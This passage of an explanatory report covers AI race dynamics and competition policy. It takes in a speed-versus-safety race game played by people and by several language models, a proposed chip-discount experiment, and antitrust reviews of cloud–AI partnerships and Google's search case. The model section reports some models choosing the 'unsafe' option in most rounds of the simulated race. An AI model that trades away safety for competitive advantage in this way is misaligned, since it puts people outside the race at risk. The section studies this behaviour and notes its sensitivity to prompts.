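- A safe choice moves the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half.
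- Each round also pays a little. Two safe players earn 1 point each and two unsafe players earn 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine.
- Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. In a tie, the players share them.
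- The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the maximum risk multiplied by the player's share of unsafe choices.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The last three columns of the table show the results of applying the rules to a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe.

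| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by players | Expected points, always unsafe | Expected points, unsafe once | Expected points, always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 109 | 109 | 59 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 49 | 103 | 59 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 12 | 99 | 59 |

One unsafe choice earns so much because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. The rival can reason the same way, and both may take far more risk than either wanted. Even if the rival is unsafe in every round at the 90 percent level, copying it earns more on average (6.8 points) than staying safe (5.4 points).

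Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. It made more unsafe choices, but 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age and the pairing of players. A separate test of participants' taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

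The rival's behaviour predicted a player's choices much better. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This favours the models in which rivals respond to a developer's restraint, but the evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. But after a player's own unsafe choice, a larger lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed. Everyone also started level, so players usually got ahead by choosing unsafe.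 This makes it hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits of the players who had one.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. The table gives the rounded share of unsafe choices for five of the models, alongside the human results.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
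|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models were Anthropic's. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe in 22 percent of its choices over the first five rounds.

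People's play varied much more than any single model's. At every risk level, some people almost always played safely and others almost always unsafely, while each model's play mostly stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play. People produced all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. If many companies relied on the same model for strategic advice, their decisions could therefore become more alike.

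Races with three to five players used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results don't show how an extra competitor affects these rates, because adding players also changed the earnings in each round, and each figure comes from only 30 races.

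In the larger races, a player's position can also be a misleading guide to what makes it unsafe. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages unsafe choices. But when its instructions described a company head who liked risk, it was unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suggest that the boldest players had moved to the front by being unsafe.

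It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested this on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Changing the attitude to risk described in the instructions from the most cautious to the boldest also raised unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models respond to a particular prompt than of any settled attitude to safety. They are weak evidence of how executives would behave, and the experiments included none of the models that led the rankings in November 2026.

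### How to test cheaper chips directly

A company with its own chips has lower costs than its rivals, which is different from starting a step ahead. In the experiments by Aghion and colleagues, Kassab and Xie, and Fernández Domingos and Han, both players faced the same prices and got their positions from a random draw or a few minutes of play. A company that has spent ten years and billions of dollars on chips may feel it has to justify the expense, and its board or shareholders can demand faster results or cut off the money. In the AI race game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm people who had no part in the race.

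A better test could work like this:

1. Two players receive equal budgets in each round and use them to buy progress and precautions.
2. The computer assigns each pair to one of four groups. In the first, nobody gets a discount. In the second, both players pay 38 percent less, roughly Google's estimated saving on its Ironwood chip. In the third, only one player gets that discount, and in the fourth, one player pays 90 percent less.
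3. A disaster takes money from both players and from a third person who has no say in the race.
4. In a follow-up, some favoured players must first pay for their discount through several loss-making rounds, while an investor decides whether to keep funding them. Others may sell cheap inputs to their rival.

Spending on progress would show whether the discount speeds up the race, and spending on precautions would show whether it makes the race safer. The number of players who stop investing would show whether it drives rivals out. The last two groups would also test Jensen and colleagues' prediction that a moderate discount for one developer can reduce safety while a very large one restores it.

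The experiment would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, and more if partners tend to behave alike. This estimate is based on Fernández Domingos and Han's data, in which individual players' shares of unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Their groups had between about 100 and 140 people. Four groups of 370 would cost at most about £10,400 at the rates they paid, before fees and the third person's money.

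Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Economists have run contests in which effort costs one player less than the other, but without a choice between speed and safety.

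## What competition authorities and courts have found

Google and Amazon supply chips and data centres to developers whose models compete with their own. Their contracts give them good reasons to deliver, but competition authorities want to know whether a supplier could earn more by holding a rival back. Authorities in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China have examined parts of the AI industry. A US court has found that Google broke the law, but the case concerned internet search rather than chips, cloud computing or AI models.

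### How a supplier could shut out its rivals

Foreclosure is the legal term for a supplier's refusal, or worsened terms, that keeps a rival from an input it needs. In AI it could happen like this:

1. A company owns chips and data centres that other developers need.
2. It also sells its own models, so it competes with some of its customers.
3. It charges those customers more, gives them chips late, ties them to its cloud with exclusive terms, or copies what it learns about their plans.
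4. Their models become worse or more expensive, and some of their users move to the supplier's models.

The supplier gives up revenue when it does this, so foreclosure pays only in some conditions. A simple version of the calculation is:

L × V × (D − e) > M

M is the supplier's profit from selling compute to the rival, and V is the profit from the rival's whole business. L is the share of that business the rival would lose without the compute. D is the share of the lost business that would move to the supplier's own models, and e is the share of the rival that the supplier owns. The formula assumes that the business is equally profitable for both companies.

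Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is $2 billion, V is $10 billion, D is 30 percent and the supplier owns none of the rival. If the rival can buy most of its compute elsewhere and loses only 20 percent of its business, the supplier gains $0.6 billion by refusing to sell, which is less than the $2 billion it gives up. If there is no other supplier and the rival loses all of its business, the gain is $3 billion, so refusing is more profitable. But if the supplier also owns 15 percent of the rival, the gain falls to $1.5 billion, and selling is again more profitable.

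A supplier's stake in a rival can therefore protect that rival. It also gives the supplier a new reason to disadvantage other developers, because they compete with a company it partly owns.

### What integration can do for customers

When two companies in a supply chain both have market power, each adds its own profit margin, and the customer pays both. This is called double marginalisation, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 1950 paper by the economist Joseph Spengler. Suppose the compute for one unit of an AI service costs $20 to provide, and users buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. If one company controls the compute and another controls the model, the compute company makes the most profit by charging the developer $60 per unit, and the developer then charges users $80. They sell 20 units and make $1,200 between them. A single company that owned both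 would charge users only $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600.

The gain is smaller if either company has strong competitors, and a well-designed contract can achieve some of it without a merger. Integration can also have a drawback, which *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses in a two-period model. In the first period, a developer sets a licence fee and decides how much technical help to publish. Another company, the deployer, adapts the model for its product and gets better at this as people use the product. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model and the deployer can switch.

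If the developer and the deployer merge, the licence fee between them disappears and the developer shares everything. The merged company adapts the model more thoroughly and learns more from its users, but it must keep using its own model even if a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises profits and benefits consumers when experience with a model greatly reduces the cost of adapting it later, but it can leave both the companies and their customers worse off when experience helps only a little.

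Google's position is less rigid than this, because its cloud sells Anthropic's models as well as its own. The economic model also covers only AI developers and the companies that build products with their models, so it can't show whether a developer should own chips. It suggests that an authority should find out how easily customers can take their experience to another AI model, since two equally integrated companies could have opposite effects.

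### The US study of three partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand over information for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), gives an unusual view of the companies' private documents, although the staff removed many of the names.

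Some of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them as spending on their cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. One cloud company wrote that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

The cloud companies also learned a lot about developers they compete with. One called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. One tracked a partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on a partner's output. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

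Switching suppliers can be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. The FTC staff also noted that customers could get Google's and Amazon's chips only through those companies' own clouds. Google now sells some of its chips, called TPUs, directly.

The closest thing to evidence of harm is an internal document from 2023 in which a cloud company admitted that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. But GPUs were scarce everywhere at the time, so start-ups might have gone without them even if the partnerships had never existed.

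The FTC staff listed three possible harms: less compute and talent for other developers, higher switching costs, and an unfair advantage from confidential information. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported publishing the study but objected to this list. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and advised people to skip the chapter containing the list or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He became the FTC's chairman a few days later. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the study's significance as uncertain.

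### Merger reviews and Nvidia

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a partnership as a merger if one company gains enough control over another. The lowest level of control that qualifies is "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, which means deciding that policy in practice, and the highest is full legal control. The CMA can also investigate when a company moves from one level to the next.

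The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, possibly with Microsoft's help. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft had gained de facto control of OpenAI. It was concerned that Microsoft might then restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, or that other sellers of AI computing might lose an important customer.

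In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. In January, Microsoft had given up much of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which helped its case. The CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns. According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, critics suspected that government pressure to promote economic growth had influenced the decision.

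The CMA could not review the influence Microsoft gained over OpenAI in 2019 because the legal deadline, normally four months after a deal is completed or becomes public, had passed. In 2019 it had seen no reason to investigate, since OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the industry was young. Long-term investments often look harmless while an authority can still stop them, and may become important only after the deadline has passed.

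The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google held only non-voting shares and had no board seat, and Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud supplier. The law firm Weil emphasises that Google's supply agreements were not exclusive. The decision applied only to the partnership as it stood then. Anthropic has since promised Google far more money, but it has also found more suppliers, so a new review might well reach the same conclusion.

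The CMA also found that it had no power to review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. It could review Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at Inflection, an AI start-up, but approved the deal because Inflection had little business in Britain, as Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* explains.

The European Commission published a study of competition in generative AI in 2024. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises the study's main concerns as access to key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution. These were possible sources of market power, not findings against a company.

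Nvidia has faced several inquiries. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop it from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, arguing that Nvidia could restrict their access to those designs. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. In December 2024 the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software divides work among GPUs. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator gave few details and announced the finding during trade talks with the United States, so the finding is weak evidence that Nvidia harmed its competitors.

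| Subject | Proceeding | Result | Harm to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cloud partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic | US staff study | Report in January 2025 | Possible harms only |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK merger review | No power to act, March 2025 | No decision |
| Google and Anthropic | UK merger review | No power to act, November 2024 | No decision |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK merger review | Approval, September 2024 | No concerns |
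| Nvidia and Mellanox | Chinese investigation | Preliminary finding of a breach, September 2025 | Few public details |
| Google's search business | US court case | Ruling against Google, August 2024 | Proven at trial, now under appeal |

### The search case against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google paid Apple, phone makers and others tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the exclusive default. These agreements kept rivals from getting the search traffic they needed to improve, and discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Mehta also found that Google could charge advertisers more than it could have in a competitive market.

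That finding affects the argument for patient owners, because advertising profits helped pay for Google's chips, self-driving cars and quantum computers. Advertisers who paid too much may have funded part of that research. Nobody has calculated how large that part was, and Google would have been very profitable even with more competition.

The US Department of Justice at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic, one of Google's strongest competitors, objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

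By then, chatbots had become important to the case. They had hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but Mehta wrote in September 2025 that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He used this as a reason both to extend the remedy and to soften it. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes what he decided:

- Google may not use exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its AI products.
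- It must give qualified competitors a single copy of some of its search index, and some data about how people use its search engine.
- It must supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. In the first year, they can use Google's results for at most 40 percent of their searches, and the limit then falls.
- It can keep its Chrome browser.
- It can go on paying to be the default, as long as the agreement isn't exclusive.

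AI developers can qualify for the data and search results if they plan to compete in search. Mehta allowed the payments partly because AI developers had more money than older search engines and could make competing offers. He admitted that Google might still outbid them. That is a real risk, since Alphabet is highly profitable and Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter of 2026. But ChatGPT became a serious threat to Google without being the default search engine in any leading browser.

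Both sides have appealed. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), Google's head of regulatory affairs argues that people choose Google's search engine because they want it, and that the company faces "intense competition" from established companies and well-funded start-ups. Google also argues that Mehta should have worked out what rivals would have gained without its illegal conduct, and limited the remedy to that. The government replies that nobody can reconstruct more than ten years of a changing industry so precisely. It adds that Google itself proposed that the restrictions on its contracts cover AI products.

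In February, Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported the government's own appeal, which seeks a ban on the payments. Mehta had rejected a ban because it might hurt the companies that receive the payments. The Department of Justice argues that a judge must first make sure a remedy restores competition, and can consider harm to others only when choosing between remedies that do. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists support the department in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*.

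Google filed its opening brief on 22 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, and the government answered on 21 October. The court had not set a date for oral argument by then. The government is not asking again for the sale of Chrome, so even an outright government victory would not break up Google.

### Whether governments should intervene

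Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a model is very expensive but running it for another customer costs little, so the largest developer has the lowest average cost. They suggest regulating leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, by requiring reasonable prices, safety standards and equal access for customers. A similar duty for compute might require Google to offer TPUs to rivals on the same terms it gives DeepMind.

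Courts have already imposed access duties on Google. Besides the search remedy, an appeals court in 2025 upheld an order that opened Google's catalogue of Android apps to competing app stores. Unlike data, though, a chip can't serve two developers at the same time, so in a shortage somebody would have to decide who gets the chips, even if every developer were charged the same price.

The FTC quoted Lina Khan, who led the agency when it published its study, as saying that partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Marciniak favours rules that make it easier to switch providers, and more public research capacity so that universities can test companies' claims independently. Vipra and Korinek also recommend limits on vertical integration. Fully separating DeepMind from Google would remove Google's incentive to favour it, but would also end any savings from designing chips and models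 together and leave DeepMind without Google's advertising profits to rely on.

Limits on cross-holdings, such as the sale the Department of Justice first proposed, would stop a supplier from profiting when it favours a developer it partly owns. They would also remove the protection the stake gives that developer, so a forced sale would work best if the developer had many other suppliers.

Ferguson, joined by his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, warned that hasty regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries. But he thought authorities should stop large companies from controlling AI start-ups to protect themselves. The think tank ITIF opposes breaking up large technology companies because it sees them as patient investors. Mehta addressed a related concern by narrowing Google's duty to share data so that Google and its competitors would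 still have reason to innovate.

Disclosure rules can also raise prices. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a developer may charge a low fee at first to attract a customer it hopes to keep. If a government makes the developer publish everything that helps customers adapt its AI model, the customer can leave more easily, so the developer may charge more from the start. Customers then adapt the AI model less, and the rule can do more harm than good. This problem can disappear if customers can apply what they have learned to another AI model.

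Akimitsu argues that the debate focuses on the wrong companies. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the 1,800 at which US authorities consider a market highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging, which joins processors and memory, scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000.

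The index treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated competitors, even though Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies many of its chips, so the scores for models and clouds may be too low. Akimitsu also concludes that competition law can't reach the most concentrated suppliers because they are under foreign or state control. China's case against Nvidia suggests that a government can sometimes act against a foreign company that wants to sell in its market, though it can't easily create a second supplier.

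More competition could also make AI less safe. Vipra and Korinek point out that a dominant developer has more reason to take account of the risks it creates, while competitors may release products sooner and spend less on safety research. Breaking up a dominant developer could therefore speed up a race, as several of the formal models also imply. A government might find a few large developers easier to monitor than dozens of small ones. But Vipra and Korinek worry that a dominant company could gain too much influence over its regulators, and that a flaw in one widely used model could affect the whole economy.

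The risk of speeding up a race depends on the intervention. Separating DeepMind from Google would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, although DeepMind might face more pressure to earn money quickly. Splitting one developer into two would add a competitor. Guaranteed access to chips could add several more if it gave smaller companies enough compute to reach the frontier.
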